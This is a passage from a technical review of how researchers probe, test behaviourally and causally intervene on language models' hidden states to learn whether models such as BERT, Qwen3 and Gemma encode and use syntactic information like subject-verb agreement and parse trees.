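Models can all use the trees they encode and still differ little in accuracy, so a correlation across models may not detect that use. Suppose every model chooses the right verb form 90% of the time when it has encoded the subject–verb link and 60% when it hasn't. A model that encodes the link in 70% of sentences would score 81%, and one that encodes it in 74% would score 82.2%. Both rely heavily on the link, but differences in vocabulary or training text could easily obscure the 1.2-point gap. Agarwal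 and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracy varied too little for the head-word probe to predict it.

A strong correlation would be just as hard to interpret. Increasing model size might improve both probe scores and behaviour, even if none of the models use the tree that the probe recovers.

Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states, and they remark that without a correlation there was no causal link to investigate. But an intervention can show that one model uses its syntax tree regardless of what the other 31 do. They also rightly point out that the effects of Tucker, Qian and Levy's 2021 interventions were inconsistent across models and probes.

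Their study does give good reason not to rank models by UUAS. A researcher who wants to know which of two models handles English grammar better should compare them on minimal pairs, because no probe in the study came close to predicting which one does.

### Three measurements of the same sentences

Lu and colleagues looked for the point at which information gets lost between the hidden states and the answer. Their 2026 study of control verbs used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of them like "John told Mary to leave" and half like "John promised Mary to leave". They took three measurements of whether a model can tell who leaves:

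- Behaviour. The model reads the sentence and a prompt, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible answers. One prompt asks who leaves, and the other offers two paraphrases.
- Readout. A language model turns its last hidden state into word scores by multiplying it by an output matrix. The researchers apply the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers and check which of the two names scores higher.
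- Probe. A linear probe learns to choose between the two names from the hidden states of one, two or three words. The researchers test it on each sentence after training it on the other 47.

The readout is useful because it involves no training, so it cannot learn the task from labelled examples. But the model learned its output matrix only for the last layer, so a poor readout from a middle layer may mean that the layer stores the answer in a form the matrix cannot decode.

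The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50%. The first three columns cover all 48 sentences, and the last two cover only the 24 "promised" sentences.

| Model | Behaviour | Best readout | Best probe | Probe, "promised" | Same probe, new verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 47.2 |
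| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 91.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 30.6 |

In all seven models, the probe did at least as well as the readout, and the readout did at least as well as behaviour. Lu and colleagues take this order as evidence that models encode more than they use in their answers. But the order is partly due to how they chose the scores. The behaviour score is an average over two prompts, while the readout score is the best across all layers, and the probe score is the best across all layers and five choices of input words. On 48 two-way choices, the best of 20 independent sets of random guesses would average about 63% correct. Neighbouring layers resemble each other,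 so picking the best score inflates it by less than this, but the probe scores of around 60% for Gemma and the tuned Llama could well be luck.

The widest gap was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. When asked who leaves in the "promised" sentences, the model was right 25.0% of the time, while the readout reached 66.7% and the probe 90.3%. With 24 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the behaviour score runs from about 12% to 45%, which is below 50%, so the model did tend to choose the wrong name. The probe's 90.3% is less certain, as the last column of the table shows.

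For that column, Lu and colleagues trained the probe without any sentence containing a given main verb and then tested it on sentences with that verb. Accuracy for this model fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, which is no better than guessing. The probe had apparently learned which verbs behave like "promise" rather than how to recover who leaves. The test is somewhat harsh, because all eight German "promised" sentences use the same verb, so leaving it out removes a third of the examples of this type and tilts the training set towards "told". But the probe still reached 97.2% on the same test for the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct. In the six smaller models, the probe gives little evidence that the hidden states encode who leaves in the "promised" sentences.

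For the largest model, the weak point is the behaviour score. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Lu and colleagues also tried prompts that average over both orders. The table shows accuracy on the "promised" sentences in percent:

| Prompt | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 25.0 | 79.2 |
| Choice of paraphrase | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Choice of answer, both orders | 50.0 | 93.8 |
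| Choice of label, both orders | 64.6 | 95.8 |

Balancing the order closes most of the gap, and the larger model then answers almost as well as the probe. So the larger model encodes the right answers and usually gives them if the prompt is fair. The smaller model answers poorly, and there is only weak evidence that it encodes the right answers. The study still shows how much a behavioural score can depend on the prompt. The larger model's accuracy on the same 24 sentences ranged from 58% to 96% across these four prompts, and was 50% under another scoring method.

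Lu and colleagues also pushed the smaller model's hidden states along the direction the probe had found, but this flipped none of the answers they were trying to change. Replacing whole hidden states with those from another sentence did have an effect. The strongest effect came ten layers after the probe's best layer, so choosing a layer by its probe score would have missed it.

### Patterns across the literature

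Graichen and colleagues compared probing and behaviour on a much larger scale by reviewing 337 articles published up to July 2025. The 147 probing studies they covered had an 85% success rate, which varied little between phenomena such as agreement, word order and the scope of negation.

Behavioural results differed across grammatical phenomena. The review collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, 11 of which gave results by category. The median model scored over 85% in every agreement category, but below 75% on binding, argument structure, quantifiers, islands and several others. Most of these weaker categories depend on meaning as well as form. Ellipsis was an exception, since several models did as well as people on it despite its links to meaning, but BLiMP tests only a narrow and perhaps easy kind. The best models matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories, and only 8 of 368 results were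 no better than the baseline.

The review also covers 1,557 accuracy scores from outside the benchmarks, in 113 languages. Models again did better than average on agreement and parts of speech, and worse on negation and argument structure. They also did worse on hierarchical structure, which is part of form, so the division between form and meaning is less clear than the BLiMP results suggest.

Graichen and colleagues see the mismatch as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them. The conclusion is right, but this comparison supports it less than it seems to. The behavioural results are percentages, while each probing study is classed only as a success, a failure or something in between, based on what its authors reported. A probe that recovers 60% of one kind of link and 90% of another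 may count as a success for both. Graichen and colleagues would then find no difference between phenomena even if probes recovered some much better than others, as Vigneaux and colleagues found for grammatical relations.

Publication bias, a possible reason for the high success rate according to the review, would also shrink the differences in success rates between phenomena. Suppose that probing succeeds in 70% of attempts for one phenomenon and 40% for another, and that researchers publish every success but only a fifth of their failures. The published success rates would be 92% and 77%, a difference of 15 points instead of 30.

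The review also found that models that do well in one BLiMP category tend to do well in the others, which suggests that BLiMP measures a fairly general ability. Larger models and those trained on more text have more of it. If UUAS measured the same ability, it should have correlated with BLiMP accuracy across the 32 models in the regression. However, the review includes some very small models, so its scores probably vary more than those of Agarwal and colleagues, which would make a relation easier to see.

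### Probing and testing for the same thing

Holmes, a benchmark that Andreas Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, collects probing datasets so that researchers can reproduce probe results and compare them with behaviour across many phenomena. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) evaluates small and compressed models with the benchmark's shorter version, FlashHolmes, and reports that FlashHolmes has nearly 200 datasets for 66 tasks in morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. Some of the tasks come from BLiMP, so a researcher can probe for a phenomenon and test the model's output on similar material.

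Lu and colleagues cite Holmes as showing that probing results and behaviour diverge across many phenomena and types of model. They also cite *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* as finding that models' hidden states contain more information than is present in their outputs. Holmes has had little influence on syntax research. In the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, BLiMP appeared 29 times and Holmes once.

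Tree probes and minimal pairs also measure different things, which may be one reason they disagree. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, removed this difference by probing for grammaticality itself in 25 left-to-right models. Their probe is a single direction θ, the average hidden state at the final punctuation mark of grammatical sentences minus the same average for ungrammatical ones. The score of a new sentence with hidden state h is θ · h. They computed θ from example sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook, then applied it to all of BLiMP.

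For every minimal pair, Li and Kim then checked whether the probe preferred the acceptable sentence and whether the model gave it the higher probability. In the smallest models, probability was more accurate. In larger ones, the probe was about as accurate as probability and sometimes more so. The average difference ranged from 13.4 points in favour of probability to 6.9 points in favour of the probe. The results also depended on the phenomenon. On some sets of pairs the probe did better for nearly all the models, and on others probability did.

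The probe used more than a sentence's probability. Li and Kim retrained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to associate low probability with grammaticality. On average, accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points for any model.

Li and Kim suggest that some grammatical information in the hidden states does not reach the model's output. But a model could also use the information fully and still prefer an ungrammatical sentence because word frequency or plausibility outweighs it. It is also unclear how the direction θ relates to parse trees. Li and Kim propose checking whether probes for syntactic structure fail on the sentences that their probe classifies as ungrammatical.

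## Changing what the probe found and watching the output

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses what a probe recovers. The researcher alters the part of a hidden state that the probe relies on, runs the model's remaining layers on the altered state, and checks whether the model predicts different words. The alteration can remove a property, such as the subject's number, or change its value.

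### Removing a property

Most removal experiments use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which researchers first developed to strip bias from models' representations. It has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states of one layer.
2. Remove from every hidden state the direction that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states and remove its direction too.
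4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

If the probe has a single list of weights θ, step 2 replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

which is the same as multiplying h by the matrix I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖².

Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers, with (2, 1) for "keys" and (−0.4, −2.2) for "key". A probe for grammatical number has learned θ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The probe's score θ · h is 2 for "keys" and −2 for "key", so a positive score means plural. Removing θ from "keys" gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Removing it from "key" gives (−0.4, −2.2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6), so later layers cannot use these hidden states to distinguish the two words.

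INLP repeats the procedure because real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, and a second probe can often recover the property from the dimensions that remain. It removes only what a linear probe can find. In the toy network whose output is the product ab, the first probe would do no better than guessing, so INLP would stop and leave the property intact.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses INLP to test whether BERT-base needs six linguistic properties to predict words. It removes each property from the last layer and adds two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any large change to a hidden state may hurt prediction. The second gives the correct labels back as extra input and retrains the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the earlier drop.

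The table gives percentages, apart from the number of directions. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
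| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech give the clearest positive result. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. The result for dependency labels is much weaker, because INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector. Removing that many random directions did almost as much damage, and giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

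A probe recovers phrase boundaries far better than guessing does, yet removing them made BERT's predictions slightly better, which suggests that BERT doesn't rely on them. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the properties have very different baselines. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy but beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. Subtracting the baseline from each probe's accuracy gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. Neither correlation is reliable with only six properties, so the case against using probe accuracy to infer use rests on the phrase-boundary result.

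In these tests BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which explains the 94%. When the researchers blanked out that word, accuracy started at 57.0%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it to 54.6%. Accuracy dropped mainly on grammatical words. It went from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

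The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. With the word blanked out, removing coarse parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could recover them accurately only towards the last layers. Removing phrase boundaries did some harm in layers 5 to 7, so the null result at the last layer does not show that BERT does not use them.

### Removing too much

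Random directions are a weak control if the probe has learned something that is only correlated with the property. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The second encodes the property, and the model's output depends only on whether the first is positive. The ideal probe direction is (0, 1), but if the two numbers are positively correlated in the training data, the probe may learn (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction from (1, 2) gives (−0.32, 0.24). The first number has changed sign, so the output changes, even though the model never used the property.

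Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even under favourable conditions. Even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, a probe trained to separate the classes by the widest margin will also put weight on features that correlate with the property in the hardest cases. They then applied INLP to classifiers that could not have learned to use a property, because it never varied in their training data. On MultiNLI, where the property was the presence of negation words, repeated removal reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

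The risk is high for syntax because a word's dependency label correlates with its part of speech and position. Removing fewer directions limits the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with two alternatives to INLP. Mean projection takes the average hidden state of the words with a given label, subtracts the average for all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It needs one direction per label, or 41 for dependency labels, whereas INLP used 779 projections in the rerun. LEACE removes equally few directions and guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

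| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal hurt more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the rerun gives no evidence of use for those two. The other two methods give evidence of use for all three, but removing dependency labels causes a loss of 7 to 15 points, far less than the original 87. Some of that loss may still come from correlated features, because the difference between two averages reflects every way the two groups of words differ. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found that many papers since 2024 cite INLP without mentioning either alternative.

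### Removing grammatical number

Grammatical number is better suited to removal experiments than dependency labels. It has two values, so INLP needs to remove few directions, and agreement tests measure a task that requires it. Lasri and colleagues removed number from BERT-base one layer at a time, either at the subject or at the blanked-out verb, and measured how often BERT still chose the right verb form. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

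| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at the subject | 32 | 29 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at the verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most 1 point in these layers. In a stricter control, the researchers removed the directions that encode number in nouns at the verb, and those that encode number in verbs at the subject. Neither removal had much effect. These directions come from real linguistic differences, so the small effect suggests that INLP was not simply damaging the hidden states. It also shows that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and in verbs.

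BERT thus depends on number at the subject in the lower layers and at the verb from layer 9. Most of the number information reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40. This is hard to reconcile with Hanna and colleagues' finding that BERT uses number only at the subject and at words that agree with it.

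At layer 8, removing number information at the subject lowers performance by 4 points, while removing it at the verb does not lower it. BERT must encode the subject's number somewhere at that layer, because it later predicts the right verb. A researcher who tested only layer 8, one position at a time, would wrongly conclude that number hardly matters there.

### Reversing a property

Removal can at best reduce a two-way choice to guessing, and so can careless damage. Reversing a property allows a sharper prediction, namely that the model will make the opposite choice. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used INLP to find eight perpendicular directions b₁ to b₈ that encode number, each of length 1, and changed each hidden state by

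h̃ = h − α Σ (bⱼ · h) bⱼ

Setting α = 1 removes grammatical number from the hidden state, and setting α = 2 produces the state's mirror image. In the two-dimensional example, α = 2 changes "keys" to (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), which is the hidden state of "key".

The experiment used sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" blanked out. Before the intervention, BERT-base chose the right form 91.7% of the time. Reversing grammatical number in every word's hidden state at layer 8, with α = 5, made it choose the wrong form 84.6% of the time, which random damage would be very unlikely to do. Another 25 versions of BERT, trained from different starting weights, gave similar results.

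Reversing number at the subject alone, also at layer 8, left BERT correct 57.5% of the time. Together with the small losses that Lasri and colleagues found at that layer, this suggests that several positions hold the subject's number at that point. How far the number spreads depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number, and reversing it there in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows it too, and reversing number at the subject alone or at both words had no effect.

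Hao and Linzen also looked for side effects by applying the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted these words as well as before, whereas reversing eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, 53 times as high. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, because the intervention changes a hidden state in proportion to how far it already extends in the number directions, and the hidden state of a word like "the" may hardly extend in them at all.

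### Moving the boundary of a clause

Changing the boundary of a relative clause comes closer to testing whether a model uses syntax than changing number does, because the clause is part of the sentence's structure, while number is a property of words. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT placed the verb inside the clause, it should prefer "are", to agree with "officers".

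In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues trained probes to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They used matched sentences, such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that "book" appeared both inside and outside a relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the training data contained no number agreement. The researchers then pushed the hidden state of the masked verb to one side or the other of the boundaries the probes had learned.

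Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7 of BERT-base. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but the probability was already low. In sentences that BERT had got wrong before the intervention, the reduction reached 16 points. The intervention made no significant difference when the two nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Damage to BERT's general handling of number would have affected those sentences too.

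The effect appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could recover the boundary accurately at every layer. A weaker effect also appeared when the probes had been trained on a different type of relative clause, so BERT seems to encode being inside a relative clause in a way that is partly shared across types.

A shift of 14 points is small compared with the near-total reversal of number at layer 8. Hao and Linzen take such small effects to mean that the linear encoding is only a minor part of how the model represents the feature. But Ravfogel and colleagues altered one position, while the reversal required changing all of them. The boundary also affects the verb only indirectly, by determining which noun counts as the subject.

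### Steering towards a different parse

Neither study changed a whole tree. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did so with structural probes. They start with the model's own hidden states z and choose a different parse that they want the probe to recover. They leave the probe's weights unchanged and adjust the hidden states in small steps, each of which reduces the probe's loss L on the new parse:

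z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(probe(z′), new parse)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each number in z′. Suppose two words have the one-number hidden states 0 and 2, and the probe squares the difference, giving a distance of 4. The new parse requires a distance of 1. If only the second state changes and η is 0.1, the gradient is 4 and the first step takes that state from 2 to 1.6. The next two steps take it to 1.28 and 1.02. Over the three steps, the distance falls from 4 to 2.56, 1.64 and then 1.05. The resulting hidden states, known as counterfactual embeddings, then replace the originals.

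The test sentences had two valid parses. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the boy and the dog fall together if the verb is "were", but only the dog falls if it is "was". The researchers steered the hidden states towards one parse or the other and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs in the blank. A second set used sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". The vet ran if an adverb such as "immediately" fills the blank, whereas the dog scratched the vet if "she" fills it.

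Steering with distance probes shifted BERT-large's word choice in the expected direction on both sets. Probes with two or three layers had a stronger effect than the linear structural probe. Steering with depth probes had no consistent effect, although these probes also recovered syntax well. With the three-layer distance probe, the two parses had significantly different effects on the verb in layers 4 to 21 of 24, and on the choice between adverb and pronoun in layers 5 to 19.

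This is the most direct evidence that BERT uses something like tree distance. It also eases the worry about powerful probes, because a probe that did all the parsing itself would not find anything in the hidden states that the model also uses. In the verb sentences, however, the probe may have learned from newspaper text that plural marking goes with joint subjects, in which case steering towards a joint subject could add plural marking directly. This objection applies less to the sentences about the vet, where the choice is not between singular and plural.

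Tucker and colleagues then tested a BERT model trained further to answer questions, with inputs such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse did. They suggested that this model may not use syntax, but acknowledged that they could not prove it.

### Copies that the probe ignores

A model may encode the tree twice. Suppose the two halves of each hidden state are identical, the model's later layers use the first half, and the probe uses the second. The gradient steps then change only the second half. The probe recovers the new parse, the model's output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use syntax.

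Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, tested whether the fourth layer of BERT-base encodes syntactic information redundantly. They estimated how much information each half of a word's hidden state contains about the word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half had 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the whole only 2.7, so most of the information is present in both halves. These estimates don't show that it is equally easy to extract from both.

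Their remedy, the dropout probe, is trained with a different random part of the hidden state set to zero in each batch, so it cannot depend on a single copy of the syntactic information. Gradient steps through the probe then change all the copies it has learned to use. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at recovering trees but made the interventions more effective.

Adding 40% dropout to the probes overturned two earlier null results. Depth probes now shifted BERT's choice of verb, and both depth and distance probes shifted the answers of a question-answering model. Standard probes on the question-answering model had produced only small or erratic effects. Steering the hidden states towards the correct parse improved the model's answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" That improvement would be hard to explain if the model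 made no use of the structure.

### Testing the interventions themselves

The studies so far judge an intervention mainly by its effect on the model's output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked instead whether it did what it was supposed to do to the hidden state. They trained separate validation probes on other sentences, one for the subject's number and one for the number of a different noun just before the verb, with the two made independent in the training data. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the subject's number. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how far it leaves the other noun's number alone. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

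reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The table gives the best scores for the last layer of BERT. AlterRep is the method from the study of relative clauses, RLACE is another way to remove a property linearly, and FGSM and PGD are gradient methods.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
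| FGSM | replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | replaces, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures in every layer. Gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's verb choice more.

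AlterRep and INLP used the same trained classifiers here, so the gap between them comes from replacing a value rather than deleting it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probes may be unreliable after deletion. An English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence produces a hidden state without number, and the probes never encountered one in training. INLP's low completeness is therefore partly a fault of the test, but such states are equally unfamiliar to the model's later layers, which is a reason for caution about deletion.

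Replacement can also produce unfamiliar states. With α = 5, "keys" in the two-dimensional example moves to (−4, −7), far beyond the natural position of "key" at (−0.4, −2.2). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods push hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the directions in which the states moved out of range, but it is a serious problem if the altered state activates a pathway that happens to produce the expected output, though the model never uses it on real sentences. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the distance from natural states rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

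The danger seems modest for number in BERT. Hao and Linzen found the same pattern of results with α = 2, 3 and 5, and α = 2 only mirrors the hidden state. Reporting the weakest intervention that works is an easy precaution.

### What a positive and a null result allow

A positive result is evidence that the altered directions, at that layer and those positions, affect the model's output on that task. To attribute the effect to the property itself, researchers also need to show that the output changes as grammar predicts, that altering random directions does not have the same effect, and that the output stays the same on sentences where the property is irrelevant. The relative-clause study met all three conditions. Even then, the result supports a claim only about the property that the researchers changed. For example, reversing the subject's number shows that BERT uses number to choose a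 verb, but not that it used a dependency tree to find the subject.

A null result has many possible causes:

- The probe learned its directions at the wrong word. In layers 10 to 12, reversing number had no effect when the probe had learned from subjects. With directions learned at the verb, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%.
- The model holds the property at other positions, as at layer 8, or in copies that the probe ignores.
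- Later layers rebuild the property. After removal of coarse parts of speech in BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.
- The model encodes the property in a form that the probe cannot recover.

Hao and Linzen say that their method can never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding. A null result is still some evidence if the same procedure has an effect on other models. The dropout probes changed the output of two BERT models but shifted the predictions of two inference models by no more than 1 percentage point. However, both inference models answered "entailment" to all of those test prompts, whichever parse the researchers imposed. A test of whether such a model ignores syntax would ideally use sentences on which its answer varies.

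## Planning a study that combines structural and behavioural evidence

Probes, behavioural tests and interventions support a joint conclusion only if they examine the same model on the same sentences. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, studied grammatical transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Each type of transformation changed the hidden states of Pythia-410M in a characteristic way. LLaMA3-8B, after training on the transformations, rarely produced exactly the right sentence when it had to apply two of them without seeing the result of the first. These results come from two different models, and either might have done well or badly on the other's test, so they do not show that models encode structure they cannot use.

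A study of agreement, or of any similar phenomenon, can proceed in this order:

1. State the claim: that a property is recoverable, that the model supplies it, or that the model uses it. Only a claim about use needs all the steps below.
2. Choose sentences on which grammar and the likely shortcuts give different answers.
3. Test the model's behaviour on them, having decided in advance what accuracy counts as success.
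4. Probe hidden states from the same sentences, with baselines and a control task.
5. Intervene on those hidden states, and check that the output changes as grammar predicts.
6. Repeat the tests with new words and new constructions.

### An early example

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) followed most of this procedure for negation. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance", so a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another has to reverse its answer when "not" is present. They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, 1,202 of them with "not".

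After training on a standard collection of inference examples, BERT correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, evidently because it ignored the negation. That collection contains only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, so the failure did not show that BERT was unable to learn the rule. After further training on some of the negated pairs, BERT correctly labelled 90% of other negated pairs, whose swapped nouns had not appeared in that training.

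Geiger and colleagues then probed 36 hidden states per example for the relation between the two swapped nouns. The probes had high accuracy and high selectivity at 34 of the 36, which was too many to show where BERT relied on the relation. They next chose one position and layer and replaced the hidden state there with the one from another example, for all 7 million or so pairings. If BERT uses the relation stored there, a hidden state with the opposite relation should reverse its answer, and one with the same relation should leave it unchanged. This prediction held for every replacement within a group of 98 examples and within three smaller groups. Random effects would almost never produce such large groups. But the four groups cover less than a tenth of the examples, whereas the probe results alone would have suggested that the finding was general.

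### The keys and the cabinet

Many shortcuts give the right verb for "The keys near the cabinet". The table adds sentences that defeat two of them.

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys near the cabinet | rust | rusts | rust |
| The key near the cabinets | rusts | rust | rusts |
| Near the cabinet the keys | rust | rust | rusts |
| Near the cabinets the key | rusts | rusts | rust |

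A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the first two rows wrong, and one that matches it to the first noun gets the last two wrong. A model that always prefers the same verb form gets half the rows wrong.

A left-to-right model predicts the verb in the first row from its hidden state for "cabinet", so the probe for the subject's number should use that state. The probe's sentences should also include "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinets". If all four combinations are equally common, the last noun's number does not predict the subject's, and a probe on context-free vectors should score 50%. The hidden state for "cabinet" may still contain traces of the word "keys" itself, so the test sentences need subjects that were absent from the probe's training data.

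The choice of intervention depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the model uses the subject's number, a researcher can take "The keys near the cabinet" and replace the number value at "cabinet" with the one from "The key near the cabinet". The model should then prefer "rusts". To test whether the model uses the link between subject and verb, the researcher has to change which noun counts as the subject. If "cabinet" becomes the subject, the model should prefer "rusts" after "The keys near the cabinet" but still prefer "rust" after "The keys near the cabinets", where both nouns are plural. An intervention that changed only number would change the preferred verb form in both cases.

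The next table applies to the claim about number. "Changes" means that the verb changes as predicted, and more than it does with random directions. When the probe fails, there is no direction to change, so in those rows the researcher replaces the whole hidden state for "cabinet" with the one from the matched sentence.

| Verb choice | Probe | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | succeeds | changes the verb | The model uses this encoding of the subject's number |
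| right | succeeds | no change | The number is recoverable here, but there is no evidence that the model uses it here |
| right | fails | changes the verb | The model uses information about the subject that the probe misses |
| right | fails | no change | The model relies on another position or on an untested shortcut |
| wrong | succeeds | changes the verb | The number affects the choice, but something else outweighs it |
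| wrong | succeeds | no change | The number is recoverable, and the model probably does not use it here |
| wrong | fails | changes the verb | Information that the probe misses affects the choice, but too weakly |
| wrong | fails | no change | There is no evidence that the model encodes the number here |

The third row would be a counterexample to the claim that probe success is necessary for use, if the probe was reasonable. The smallest chat model in the control-verb study seemed to fit the sixth row until its probe's accuracy fell to chance on verbs outside the probe's training data. The conclusions in the "no change" rows are the least certain, because the model may hold copies of the number elsewhere.

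Even the first row says nothing about trees, because how the model found the subject is a matter for the other intervention.

### One signal for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Gemma 2B, a left-to-right model, handles subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The guards that hated the manager are". They used activation patching, which needs no probe. They ran the model on the singular version of a sentence, replaced the output of one component with its output from the plural version, and measured how much the scores of the two verb forms changed.

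The component with the largest effect at the last word was one of the attention heads in layer 13, which carry information from one word's position to another's. That head's output differed between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction. A neuron in the same layer responded to that direction, raising the scores of "are" and "were" when its value was positive and those of "is", "has" and "was" when it was negative.

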